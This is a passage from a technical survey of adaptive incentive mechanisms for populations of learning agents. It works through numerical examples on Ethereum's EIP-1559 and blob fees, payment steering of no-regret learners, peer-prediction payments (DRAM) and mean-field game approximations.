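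Real agents also take time to adjust. Suppose they move a tenth of the way towards their resting point in each round, and the charge moves a tenth of the way towards the current externality. If everyone starts on the fast server with no charge, the charge rises past 1/2 to about 0.62 by round 15 and then falls back. It overshoots because it keeps rising while the agents are still reacting to earlier increases. If the charge moves only a hundredth of the way in each round, it never overshoots, but it takes about 100 rounds to get within 0.05 of 1/2. The faster charge takes 26 rounds to get within that range and stay there.

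So a slow charge isn't always quicker to settle. Its advantage is that it allows a guarantee for many kinds of learner. If the charge changes much more slowly than the agents learn, then from the agents' point of view it is almost constant, and they have time to get close to equilibrium. From the designer's point of view, the agents are always almost in equilibrium. This *separation of timescales* lets Maheshwari and colleagues analyse the learning and the charge one at a time. They prove convergence under four conditions:

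- For any fixed charge, the agents' learning leads to the Nash equilibrium.
- The charge would converge if the agents were in equilibrium at every moment.
- The agents' actions and the charges stay within bounds.
- Both step sizes shrink over time, slowly enough that the process doesn't stall too early, and the designer's step shrinks faster than the agents'. For example, in round k the agents' step could be k^(−0.6) and the designer's 1/k.

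Whether the second condition holds depends on the game. Maheshwari and colleagues study a network game with finitely many agents, in which each agent's cost depends on its own action and a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. The designer wants to bring each agent to a particular level of activity. The charges converge from any starting point if any two agents influence each other equally and each agent's own action has enough weight relative to its neighbours'. The theorem also puts a technical condition on the learning rule. Equal influence is a strong requirement, because a large buyer affects small sellers far more than any one of them affects it. A variant allows unequal influence under other restrictions, but guarantees convergence only when the charges start close to the right ones.

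For routing games, in which a very large population travels between many origins and destinations, the guarantee is also only local. The designer sets each road's toll from its traffic and the slope of its delay. The tolls converge if they start close enough to the optimal ones and if every route with the lowest combined delay and toll at the optimum carries some traffic. The theorem also requires each road's delay to rise with traffic. The slow server's constant delay doesn't meet this requirement, but the charge still converges in the calculation above.

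A live platform would have trouble meeting the step-size condition because the designer can shrink its own steps but can't make independent operators shrink theirs. Small steps also make the mechanism slow to react to change. Suppose the designer uses a step of 1/k, and the upgrade that cuts the slow server's delay from 1 to 0.6 arrives after round 1,000. Even if the agents settle instantly, the charge would take about 414 more rounds to move halfway to its new best value of 0.3. With a constant step of 0.25, it would move halfway in one round.

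Frequent changes to incentives often discourage participation, which Maheshwari and colleagues give as a practical reason for moving slowly. *LLM Economist* makes a similar choice when it sets the length of a tax year. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) also has the designer update more slowly than the agents, whose learning rule is unknown. To guarantee convergence from any starting point, its designer must know a region that contains the right incentive.

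### A fee that changes with every block

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record that a network of computers maintains. Users pay to add transactions, which move money or run small programs. The network measures the computing work in each transaction in units of *gas* and groups transactions into blocks, about one every 12 seconds. The participants are many kinds of software, such as wallet apps, trading programs and simple scripts, and are not necessarily AI. The case is still useful because Ethereum has for years applied an adaptive charge to self-interested participants whom the designer doesn't control.

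Ethereum originally sold space in blocks by auction. As Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, users had to guess how much to bid and could end up significantly overpaying. A rule change known as EIP-1559 introduced a *base fee*, a price per unit of gas that every transaction in a block must pay. If b is the current fee, g the gas used in the latest block and T the target, the next fee is

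b′ = b(1 + 0.125 · (g − T)/T).

A block can hold up to 2T, so the fee rises by 12.5% after a full block, falls by 12.5% after an empty one, and stays the same after a block exactly on target. Tim Roughgarden's *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020), an economic analysis of the proposal, points out that block sizes measure demand, so the protocol doesn't have to ask users how much they value their transactions.

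Each user states the most it will pay in total and the largest tip it will give the block's producer, who chooses which transactions go in. Ethereum destroys the base fee, so the producer keeps only the tip. If producers received the base fee, they and the users could profit from side deals that undercut it. Producers could also manipulate textbook auctions such as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism by adding fake demand to push up the price.

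Leonardos and colleagues summarise Roughgarden's result as showing that the mechanism is incentive compatible for producers who care only about the current block, and for users unless the base fee is far too low. A single user can't change the base fee of the block it wants to enter, so it only has to decide whether the transaction is worth that price. If the base fee is far too low, more users want to enter than the block can hold, and they have to outbid each other with tips. The result doesn't cover producers who plan ahead and manipulate the base fee.

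### Full blocks, empty blocks and the average

The convergence theorem of Maheshwari and colleagues doesn't apply to EIP-1559, which doesn't separate timescales. The fee and the users can both react in every block, and the 12.5% step never shrinks. Leonardos and colleagues studied EIP-1559 under constant demand.

In one of their examples, 3,000 transactions arrive for each block, which has room for 1,000 and a target of 500. The users' maximum prices are evenly spaced between 200 and 230, so a fee of 225 would produce a block on target. At a fee of 216, 1,400 users are willing to pay, so the block fills up and the fee rises by 12.5% to 243, more than anyone will pay. The next block is empty, the fee falls to about 213, and another full block follows. The fee swings like this because each 12.5% step is almost as wide as the whole range of prices that users will accept.

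Wider differences between users make the fee more stable, because each change in the fee then drives out only some of them. Leonardos and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for the case where the arriving transactions would exactly fill the largest allowed block. If w is the width of the range of valuations as a fraction of the average, and valuations are spread evenly over that range, the fee converges for any step up to

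w(4 + w)/(2 + w)².

A step of 0.125 meets this condition if the range is at least about 14% of the average. Heavier demand makes stability harder to achieve.

No fixed step size is safe for every population. For any step size, Leonardos and colleagues construct a distribution of valuations that makes the fee chaotic in a formal sense. The fee can then follow cycles of every length, and paths that start close together can repeatedly separate and approach each other again, which makes long-range prediction impractical. The fee still ends up within 12.5% of the price that would put the block on target, but the block size can swing between full and empty.

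If thousands of AI agents on a platform run on the same model with similar instructions, they may place nearly the same value on a job and all drop out at the same price. A price step that worked for a varied population of users could then be far too large.

In simulations, Leonardos and colleagues found more of these swings when the network kept underpriced transactions waiting instead of discarding them. But discarding them more strictly hurt both users and producers.

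Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, prove that the long-run average block size lies between the target and about 6.27% above it, even when the fee is chaotic. The average can exceed the target because a full block multiplies the fee by 1.125 and an empty one by 0.875, so one of each multiplies it by about 0.984. If every block is either full or empty, about 53.1% must be full for the fee to stay in the same range, which gives an average size of 1.0627T.

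The excess in the real data was smaller, about 2.9% after the rule came into force and about 2.0% after Ethereum changed the way it produces blocks. Leonardos and colleagues also show how to remove the excess. Dividing the fee by 1.125 after an empty block, instead of multiplying it by 0.875, exactly cancels the increase from a full block, so the long-run average equals the target.

However, a good average can hide a bad outcome. With β = 1 in the server example, the share on the fast server alternates between 1 and 0. Its average is 1/2, which is the best split, but the average delay is 1. Similarly, blocks that are half full on average could come from a steady service or from one that shuts users out every other block.

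### Effects on users

The evidence on how users have fared is less direct. *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (2026) reports that earlier research found volatile fees and a poor user experience under the auction, and that later studies found steadier gas prices and less variation in fees under EIP-1559. A comparison over time can't fully separate the effect of EIP-1559 from changes in demand.

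*Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) describes how predictable fees let a wallet estimate a transaction's cost from recent blocks and plan around it. The same predictability also deters people from taking part when fees are high. They may be waiting for a cheaper moment or giving up altogether, and we can't tell which from the fee record alone.

Accounts of the fee's stability also differ. Leonardos and colleagues wrote in 2022 that later observations had confirmed the alternation between full and empty blocks. *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* cites an empirical study as confirming that the fee is stable on a single chain. Both could be right if the alternation comes in short spells, as it did in the 2021 simulations.

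The same paper shows that in a system of several chains, load can swing between extremes at an update rate that is stable on one chain. Competing platforms for AI agents might face a similar problem if agents can switch easily, since a small increase in one platform's charge could drive away much of its load. *Bandwidth Fee Mechanisms for Certified Transaction Dissemination* (2026) applies a similar fee to network bandwidth and finds that price and supply also oscillate away from equilibrium if the step is too large.

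### Later changes to the rules

In March 2024 Ethereum added a second adaptive fee, for *blobs*, 128-kilobyte packages of data that the network keeps for about 18 days. The main buyers are rollups, services that process transactions elsewhere and post compressed records of them to Ethereum. *Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (2026) describes how the protocol keeps a running total of blob use above the target and sets the fee as an exponential function of that total. Unless the fee has reached its minimum, equal amounts of use above and below the target therefore cancel out, as in the corrected rule of Leonardos and colleagues.

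The blob fee often reached its minimum. *Do Rollups Self-Organize?* (2026) found that the five largest rollups in its sample, simulated at the rates seen from March to August 2024, would post only about 1.3 blobs per block against a target of 3. With the fee at its minimum, posting in every block was trivially the best choice, so the fee did not influence the rollups' behaviour.

Ethereum's developers have since revised the blob rules several times:

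| In force from | Upgrade | Target per block | Maximum per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2024 | Dencun | 3 | 6 |
| 7 May 2025 | Pectra | 6 | 9 |
| 3 December 2025 | Fusaka | 6 | 9 |
| 9 December 2025 | BPO1 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 January 2026 | BPO2 | 14 | 21 |

Fusaka also tied the minimum blob fee per unit of gas to roughly one sixteenth of the ordinary base fee. The protocol adjusts the price automatically, but people still decide the target, maximum and floor. Researchers are also debating whether the other resources a transaction uses should have separate prices. *More Meters or More Prices?* (2026) compares fee mechanisms that use one price with those that use several.

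### Scale and welfare

Ethereum's experience is good evidence that a central charge can operate at scale. *Do Rollups Self-Organize?* uses data from 1,218,246 blocks produced in less than six months, during which the base fee changed automatically from one block to the next. Each update uses only the current fee, the target and the size of the last block. The calculation is therefore the same for a hundred users as for a hundred million, and it requires no information about who the users are or how many there are. The protocol destroys the base fee instead of refunding it equally, so an operator gains nothing by registering a thousand idle accounts.

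But a few independent decision-makers can produce many transactions. Just 18 rollups accounted for 86.3% of the transactions that posted blobs in that period. One price also works well mainly because the users compete for one resource. It couldn't account for harm to others that depends on whom an agent deals with or what it says.

The same simplicity limits what the case can show about welfare. The base fee adjusts to reach a chosen quantity, whereas the rule of Maheshwari and colleagues moves the charge toward the measured externality. Suppose the server example used an Ethereum-style rule with a target of x = 1/2. After the upgrade that cuts the slow server's delay to 0.6, the rule would reach its target with a charge of 0.1, and the average delay would be 0.55. The externality rule would move the charge to 0.3 and the average delay to 0.51. A designer who monitored only the load would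 not detect the extra delay under the Ethereum-style rule, because the load would be on target.

Block sizes also can't measure what a transaction was worth to its user, or what the users who stayed away would have gained. Purchases are an imperfect measure even of use, because a rollup pays for a whole blob even when it fills only part of it. Destroying the fee also affects who benefits. In the original server example, it would leave the agents no better off than having no mechanism, as would letting a profit-seeking provider keep the money.

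## Steering learners and eliciting private information with payments

The externality rule assumes that each charge leads to exactly one equilibrium and that the designer can calculate the harm each action causes. The first assumption fails when agents can get stuck in a bad equilibrium even though a better one exists. The second fails when the designer relies on agents' reports and can't check them. Payments can help with both problems if each agent's payment depends on what the others do.

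### A stag hunt

In a *stag hunt*, two agents each choose Stag or Hare. Stag yields 1 if both choose it and nothing otherwise, while Hare always yields 1/2. For example, Stag could mean reserving computing time for a joint job that needs both agents, and Hare could mean doing a smaller job alone. Both playing Stag and both playing Hare are Nash equilibria. An agent prefers Stag only if it expects the other to play Stag more than half the time.

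The externality rule doesn't help agents that are stuck on Hare. An agent that plays Hare gets a payoff of 1/2 regardless of what the other agent does, so the other agent imposes no externality on it and is charged nothing.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, show how a designer can use payments to steer such agents toward an equilibrium it has chosen. The designer knows the game and sees what the agents do in each round. It can pay agents but can't fine them. The method assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners, that their regret takes the payments into account, and that the designer knows an upper limit on that regret. Steering succeeds if play approaches the target equilibrium while the average payment per round approaches zero.

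In the stag hunt, the designer can promise 1 to any agent that plays Stag while the other plays Hare. Stag then yields 1 and Hare 1/2, whatever the other agent does. If each agent's total regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, each can have played Hare at most 200 times, because it loses 1/2 every time it does. The designer pays an agent only when the other plays Hare, so it pays each agent at most 200 in total, an average of 0.02 per round. Each agent gains 1/2 per round when both move from Hare to Stag, and the designer pays nothing once they have.

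In other games, the target action may only tie with another action for an insured agent, so the general rule adds a small bonus, α. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that plays its target action is paid α if all the others play theirs, and 1 + α if any of them doesn't. The target action is then better than any other by at least α, so an agent with a total regret of 100 can play other actions in at most 100/α rounds.

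With two agents, 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the agents stray in at most 1,000 rounds. Each agent receives at most 0.1 per round in bonuses and 0.1 in insurance. If regret grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, it would reach 10,000 over 100 million rounds. With α = 0.01, the agents would then stray in at most 1% of rounds, and each would receive at most 0.02 per round. The average payment per round falls as T^(−1/4), but the limit on each agent's total rises from 2,000 to 2 million.

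This rule gets expensive with many agents because one stray agent triggers the insurance for all the others. If each of 1,000 agents independently strays once every 1,000 rounds on average, at least one strays in about 63% of rounds. To keep the same limit on the average payment per agent, T has to grow with the square of the number of agents. Zhang and colleagues also give a rule that compensates each agent for what it loses when others stray, which costs less when one agent has little effect on the others.

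### Why a fixed budget fails

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total of payments is enough to steer every kind of no-regret learner. Their argument, applied to the stag hunt, is as follows.

Suppose the designer has 100 units to spend in total. In any round, both agents playing Hare is still an equilibrium unless the designer offers one of them more than 1/2 to play Stag alone. The learners in the proof play Hare whenever that is an equilibrium. When it isn't, one of them plays Stag alone and is paid for it. Each such round costs the designer more than 1/2, so there are fewer than 200 of them, and the agents play Hare in all the others. Two hundred rounds hardly affect an average over millions, so these agents still count as no-regret learners.

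Such learners are contrived. Ordinary learners may well keep playing Stag once a subsidy has led them to it, and in Zhang and colleagues' stag hunt, learners that started close enough to the good equilibrium reached it without payments. A fixed subsidy could therefore work in practice, but the designer would need to know more about the learners than a limit on their regret.

### When the designer sees only what happened

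In a one-step game, an agent's action is its whole strategy, but in a game with several steps, a strategy also covers situations that may never arise. If a buyer cancels an order, for instance, the platform never learns whether the seller would have delivered. If the designer can see complete strategies, it can still steer agents with a fixed cap on each payment, and the average payment still falls as T^(−1/4). A designer that sees only the moves agents actually make can't always steer them under a fixed cap.

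Zhang and colleagues prove this with a stag hunt for n agents. Each round is one of n + 1 equally likely situations, and no agent can tell which one it is in. In n of them, a single agent acts and gets 1/2 for Hare or nothing for Stag. In the other, all the agents choose in turn, starting with a random one. Each gets 1 if they all play Stag, but as soon as one plays Hare, the round ends and everyone gets nothing. Everyone playing Stag and everyone playing Hare are both equilibria, and the first is best for all the agents.

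Suppose all the agents play Hare. The designer could pay an agent for playing Stag when it acts alone, but agents act alone just as often after everyone has moved to Stag, so the designer would have to keep paying forever. The only other opportunity to pay for Stag comes when an agent starts the group situation with Stag and the next one answers with Hare. An agent gets this opportunity 1/n as often as it acts alone, so the payment has to exceed n/2 to outweigh the 1/2 from Hare. With 100 agents it has to exceed 50, although nobody can earn more than 1 in the game itself. Any fixed cap on a single payment is therefore too low once the population is large enough.

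Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, T. The designer pays every agent a small bonus if none deviates. If some do, it pays a large sum to each agent that didn't. But the bound on the average payment falls only as T^(−1/8), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many when the designer sees complete strategies.

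These are worst cases. In most of the benchmark games that Zhang and colleagues tried, a fixed cap of 8 or less was enough to steer learners to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. However, all the learners ran the same algorithm, and independent operators might use different ones.

Payments alone also can't steer learners to every equilibrium in which agents randomise, because the learners may settle on a combination of definite actions instead. Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the designer privately recommend an action to each agent and steer the agents to follow the recommendations. Another version finds the best equilibrium while it steers, so the designer doesn't have to compute it first. Its average payments fall as T^(−1/6), but it works only if the game has one step or the designer can see complete strategies.

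### Steering a population by its distribution

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) extends steering to mean-field games. The designer bases payments on the share of agents in each state that take each action. Corecco and colleagues prove that this simplification introduces an error of order 1/√N in smooth games with N exchangeable agents.

Suppose the agents have no preference of their own between two servers, and the designer wants half of them on each. The payment for using a server is its target share minus its actual share, plus an amount that is the same for both servers and just large enough that neither payment is negative. If 80% of the agents are on the first server, the rule pays 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0 for using the first and 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 for using the second. The payment for the second falls to zero as the shares approach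 50%. When there are several states, the rule compares target and actual shares within each state, so it works even if the designer doesn't know how actions lead from one state to another.

The designer does need that knowledge to choose a good target. In each round, it observes the population's distribution and the path of one randomly chosen agent. It keeps every model that fits the data so far, finds the target that looks best under the most favourable of these models, and steers the agents towards that target. Either the target turns out to be as good as hoped, or the data help to rule out the model that favoured it. The designer changes the target only when the number of times it has observed some action in some state has doubled, so changes become rare.

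Ordinary no-regret learners may not follow a target that changes over time. Suppose the designer rewards action A for 500 rounds and then action B for 500. An agent that always plays A earns as much as it would have from the best fixed action, so it has no regret, even though it ignores the second target. Widmer and colleagues therefore assume that regret is small over every stretch of rounds. Some simple algorithms have this property, but a designer can't assume that other people's software does.

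If regret over any stretch grows no faster than √T, the average shortfall from the best population behaviour falls roughly as T^(−1/4). The average payment falls at the same rate if the agents have no preferences of their own. These bounds don't depend on N, but they grow with the number of states, actions and steps. The proof allows crowding to affect the agents' rewards but not how their states change.

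When agents do have preferences and the target isn't an equilibrium under them, the payments can't shrink to zero, because the agents would drift back. In the server example, if an agent's own reward is 1 minus its delay, the best split gives the fast server's users 1/2 and the slow server's users 0. Widmer and colleagues use a benchmark that tops everyone up to the maximum reward of 1, so that all actions are equally attractive. This costs 1/2 for each fast-server user and 1 for each slow-server user, an average of 3/4 per user in every round. They prove only that the average payment ends up no higher than this benchmark.

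Paying 1/2 only to the slow server's users would give the same split for an average payment of 1/4, and the charge with a refund costs the designer nothing. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper payments may exist and leave the search to future work. Their method also requires the designer to see noisy samples of the agents' rewards, which operators may not want to disclose.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

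A platform may ask agents to label images, rate sellers or flag faulty transactions without being able to verify most of the answers. It can instead pay each agent based on how its report compares with another agent's, which is called *peer prediction*. The right payments are hard to set because they depend on what each agent believes the other will say.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two agents that label pictures as cats or tigers. Both animals are equally common, each agent is right 90% of the time, and looking at a picture takes effort equivalent to losing 0.1. An agent that sees a cat believes that the other has seen one too with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Suppose the designer pays each agent 1 if their reports agree and fines each 1 if they differ. If the other agent reports truthfully, an agent that does the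 same gets 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.54 on average, one that reports the opposite of what it saw gets −0.74, and one that guesses without looking gets 0.

These payments are higher than necessary. With 5/32 in place of 1, a truthful agent receives 0.64 × 5/32 = 0.1 on average, exactly the cost of its effort. Han and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the agents' beliefs can almost always reduce the average payment to that cost.

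But the smaller payments fail if the agents are even slightly less accurate than the designer assumed. If they are right only 80% of the time, a truthful agent receives about 0.056, and looking at the picture is no longer worthwhile. With payments of 1, honesty remains the best choice down to an accuracy of about 66%, so the higher payment also protects a designer who doesn't know exactly how accurate the agents are.

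The Distributionally Robust Adaptive Mechanism, or DRAM, starts with a lot of this insurance and reduces it as the designer learns. It begins with a warm-up in which an outside expert supplies the correct answers and the designer pays agents for matching them. It then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the agents' beliefs from all past reports. For each label an agent can report, the designer counts how often its partner reported each of the possible labels.
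2. Build an *ambiguity set*, which contains every set of beliefs close enough to the estimate to be plausible given the amount of data.
3. Solve a linear program for payments that keep honesty best throughout the ambiguity set. The program adds a safety margin δ to each requirement. Under the estimated beliefs, an honest agent must receive at least its effort cost plus δ, a lying agent at most that cost minus δ, and an agent that doesn't look at most −δ. Among the payments that satisfy this, the program picks those whose largest payment or fine is smallest.
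4. Use these payments for twice as many rounds as the last ones, then estimate again, with a smaller ambiguity set.

If κ is the largest payment or fine, an error of η in the probabilities changes an agent's expected payment by at most 2κη. A margin of δ therefore protects against errors of up to δ/(2κ). In the cat and tiger example, a margin of 0.05 leads to a payment of about 0.26 for agreement and a fine of about 0.36 for disagreement. An honest agent receives 0.15 on average, and the designer's probabilities can be off by up to about 0.07. A margin of 0.01 reduces the average payment to 0.11, but it also reduces the tolerated error to about 0.025.

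Han and colleagues define the designer's *regret* as the total it pays above the agents' effort costs. Under DRAM, honesty is the best strategy for all N agents in all T rounds, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer chooses. The expected regret is at most of order N√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The estimation error after t rounds is of order 1/√t, and the necessary margin is roughly proportional to that error. Adding up 1/√t over T rounds gives about 2√T, which explains the √T in the bound. The bound on the extra payment per agent per round therefore falls to about a tenth when T grows a hundredfold, and it hardly depends on N.

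Any mechanism that reliably keeps agents honest has a worst-case loss of at least order N√T. Han and colleagues prove this by constructing two pairs of agents whose reports are so similar that T rounds of data can't reliably tell the pairs apart. Payments close to the minimum for one pair violate the requirements for the other, so the designer has to overpay in at least one case. In a population of many such pairs, these losses add up, which gives the factor of N.

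The guarantee has demanding conditions. The agents must be risk neutral, have constant accuracy, and be able to pay fines. They must also care only about the current round, which rules out misreporting now to get better payments later. Most importantly, honesty is an agent's best choice only if the others are honest. If both agents always say "cat" without looking, they agree and collect 5/32 each for no effort, whereas honest agents only break even.

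Han and colleagues tested DRAM in 1,000 simulated runs of a million rounds, with three agents that were right 68%, 70% and 72% of the time. No agent would have gained by lying or not looking in any run. The simulated agents always told the truth, and the researchers calculated what they would have earned by deviating, so the experiment tested the payments but not how real agents respond to them. The warm-up took around 100,000 rounds. At the assumed price of 3 per correct answer, those rounds come to roughly 300,000, a third of what the agents' effort cost over the whole run.

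### Learning preferences while a shared state changes

DRAM treats each task as separate from the next. Often, though, an action changes the conditions for everyone later on, as when agents add jobs to a shared queue or countries add to existing pollution. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, which uses pollution as its simulated example, models the shared state as

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_N u_N(t),

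where x(t) is the state at time t and uᵢ(t) is agent i's action. The designer knows A and the Bs. Each agent's cost rises with the square of its action and with the squared distance between the state and the one it prefers. The designer doesn't know the preferred states or how much weight each agent gives to the two costs.

The agents and the designer interact in seasons of several steps each. The designer announces taxes and subsidies that depend linearly on the state and on each agent's action. The agents play the Nash equilibrium for that season, and the designer receives a noisy record of what happened. The designer then updates its estimates of the agents' preferences, using a form of least squares that corrects for the noise. It calculates the payments that would be right if these estimates were exact and adds small random changes to those payments.

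Without the random changes, the payments might vary too little to reveal how the agents weigh their costs. But the changes also push the agents away from the best outcome, so the designer shrinks the changes over time. If they shrink too fast, the designer learns too slowly. With the best compromise, the upper bound on the average excess in social cost after H seasons falls roughly as H^(−1/(2n + 1)), where n is the number of variables that describe the state. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many seasons with one variable and 10²¹ times as many with ten. Learning could be faster in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for a state with many variables.

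In the long run, the taxes and subsidies cancel out on average, so the designer needs no outside money. But the agents must play the exact equilibrium in every season, which is a much stronger assumption than no-regret learning. It normally requires agents to know one another's preferences, while no-regret learners need to know only their own payoffs.

### Comparing the methods

The methods also differ in how their costs grow with the number of agents, N:

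| Method | What the designer observes | Assumption about agents | Who pays | Guarantee | Effect of a larger N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Zhang and colleagues) | Complete strategies or realised play, in a known game | No regret | Designer | Play approaches the target equilibrium and the average payment approaches zero | In one-step games, the limit on the payment per agent grows as √N; with realised play only, single payments may have to grow with N |
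| Mean-field steering (Widmer and colleagues) | The population's distribution and one random agent's path | No regret over any stretch of rounds | Designer | Behaviour approaches the best for the population; payments vanish if agents have no preferences of their own | None on the limit per agent |
| DRAM (Han and colleagues) | Reports, plus correct answers in the warm-up | Risk neutral, concerned only with the current round, honest if the others are | Designer on average, though agents pay fines in some rounds | Honest reports with high probability, at an extra cost of order N√T | Total extra cost grows in proportion to N, apart from logarithmic factors |
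| Dynamic games (*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*) | Noisy record of actions and the shared state | Exact Nash equilibrium in every season | Agents, through taxes that fund the subsidies in the long run | Social cost approaches the optimum and the average net budget approaches zero | One more set of preferences to estimate per agent; no stated growth rate |

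## Replacing a very large population with its distribution

In Widmer and colleagues' work, the limits on steering payments don't grow with the population, because the designer works with the share of agents taking each action instead of individual agents. The same simplification lets a designer compute a mechanism for a population of any size if the agents are similar and act independently.

### One agent against a distribution

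If 1,000 agents each choose one of ten servers, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint choices. When the agents are exchangeable, only the number on each server matters, which leaves about 3 × 10²¹ combinations. Letting the number of agents, N, go to infinity allows the population to be described by ten shares, one for each server, that add up to 1. This description stays the same size however many agents there are.

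A *mean-field game* is a model in which each agent responds to the distribution of a very large population instead of to individuals. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity*, names the model's two main assumptions. *Homogeneity* means that every agent faces the same rules and costs, although agents may be in different situations. *Anonymity* means that an agent is affected by how many others do something, but not by which ones do it.

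The model then needs only one representative agent, which is too small to affect the population. An equilibrium consists of a strategy that is a best response to the distribution and a distribution that results when everyone uses that strategy. With a charge of 1/2 in the server example, an agent is willing to use either server only if x = 1/2, which is the value that results when every agent picks the fast server with probability 1/2.

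An obvious way to find an equilibrium is to repeatedly compute the best response to the current distribution and then the distribution that response produces. This can fail even in the server example. At x = 0.6, the fast server costs 1.1 including the charge and the slow one costs 1, so everyone's best response is to use the slow server. That makes x = 0, which lowers the fast server's cost to 1/2, so everyone switches to it. Laurière lists several remedies, including averaging over past rounds and adding a bonus for randomising.

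Two kinds of theorem connect the model to finite populations. Under the first, if N agents all use the mean-field equilibrium strategy, the most any of them could gain by deviating approaches zero as N grows. Under the second, which is harder to prove, the equilibria of the N-agent game converge to the mean-field equilibrium. A designer would like both, because the first doesn't rule out the agents settling into a different equilibrium.

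### Adding the designer

The *parameterised mean-field game* of Corecco and colleagues adds a designer to this model. It consists of:

- a finite set of states, which describe an agent's situation, and a finite set of actions;
- the number of steps, H, and the distribution of agents over states at the start;
- the values that the designer can choose for the mechanism's parameters, θ;
- for each θ, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

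The rewards and probabilities depend on the agent's own state and action and on the population's current distribution over states and actions. A strategy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. If everyone uses π, the rules determine the population's distribution at every step, and Λ(π|θ) denotes this sequence of distributions. The designer maximises a score g(θ, Λ(π|θ)), subject to π being an equilibrium under θ. This is the earlier two-level problem, with one strategy and one sequence of distributions in place of N strategies.

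The main theorem requires the rewards, the transition probabilities and the designer's score to be *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that a change in the distribution changes them by at most a fixed multiple of that change. It also requires agents to move between states independently, given the current distribution. If N agents then all use a mean-field equilibrium strategy, no agent can gain more than an amount of order 1/√N by deviating, and the designer's expected score falls short of the mean-field score by at most the same order.

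Reducing these bounds to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many agents. The constant in front of 1/√N can also be large. It grows with the number of states and actions, and after h steps it contains the sum 1 + c + c² + … + cʰ, where c limits how strongly a deviation in the distribution carries over from one step to the next. The sum never exceeds 2 if c = 0.5, but it reaches about 10,000 after 20 steps if c = 1.5. Offsetting a factor of 10,000 would take 100 million times as many agents. The true error may be much smaller than this worst case.

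### The error on two servers

Suppose N agents each pick the fast server independently with probability 1/2. The share X that ends up there averages 1/2 but varies by chance, with a variance of 1/(4N). The expected average delay is

E[X² − X + 1] = 0.75 + 0.25/N,

or 0.7525 for 100 agents. The error shrinks faster than the theorem guarantees because chance deviations above and below 1/2 mostly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel if the designer's score had a sharp corner. If the designer wanted to minimise the distance between X and 1/2, for example, the error would be about 0.4/√N, or 0.04 for 100 agents.

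The possible gain from deviating is also small. An agent that picks the fast server adds to the load there, so under a charge of 1/2, and ignoring the refund, it expects to bear 1 + 1/(2N), compared with 1 on the slow server. It would therefore gain 1/(4N) by always choosing the slow server instead of randomising, which is 0.0025 for 100 agents.

These calculations depend on the agents choosing independently. The proof in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) makes the assumption explicit, treating the other agents' states and actions as independent draws from one distribution. Suppose instead that any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always choose the same server. The variance of X is then (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/(4N), and the expected average delay is

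0.75 + 0.25(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

As N grows, the average delay approaches 0.75 + 0.25ρ instead of 0.75. With ρ = 0.2, a million agents have an average delay of about 0.80, the same as five independent agents. With ρ = 1, the average delay is 1, as high as with no charge.

The choices of agents that run on the same model may therefore not average out. If a million agents are split equally among five models, and all copies of a model make the same choice in each round, they behave like five agents and the delay is again 0.80. Only measurement can show how strongly the choices of real language-model agents are correlated. One operator running many agents could also coordinate them on purpose.

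Some versions of the theory allow *common noise*, meaning random shocks that hit the whole population at once, and Laurière cites finite-population guarantees for them. To use these versions, the designer has to know what the shared shocks are. In the server example, it is simpler to draw lots and recommend the fast server to exactly half of the agents. No agent has a reason to ignore the recommendation, because under the charge of 1/2 neither server is cheaper. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) covers populations divided in this way, where the share of agents using each strategy matches the mean-field equilibrium to within 1/N. It proves that no agent can gain more than any chosen small amount once N is large enough, but its theorem doesn't specify how large N must be.

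### Rules with cutoffs

The Lipschitz condition excludes rules under which a tiny change in the distribution has a large effect. Suppose the fast server crashes whenever more than half of the agents use it. In the mean-field model, the share is exactly 1/2 and the server never crashes. In a finite population of independent agents, the share exceeds 1/2 by chance in nearly half of the rounds, however many agents there are. The designer can avoid this by leaving a margin. With 10,000 agents and a target of 45%, the server would crash only if the share rose ten standard deviations above the target.

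Auctions have similar cutoffs, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner. They also break the independence condition, since a good that one bidder wins is no longer available to the others. Corecco and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for *batched auctions*, in which N bidders compete over several rounds for a supply proportional to N. In each round, the mechanism uses the distribution of bids to determine what fraction of the goods to sell, then gives those goods to the highest bidders and sets the payments. One of the paper's real-world examples is transactions competing for space in an Ethereum block.

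To see the difficulty, suppose there are goods for half of the bidders, and each bidder bids either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. If one bidder bids 0.5 instead, it wins whenever fewer than half of the bids are 0.8, which happens roughly half the time in a large market. In the mean-field model, exactly half of the bids are 0.8, so the bidder never wins.

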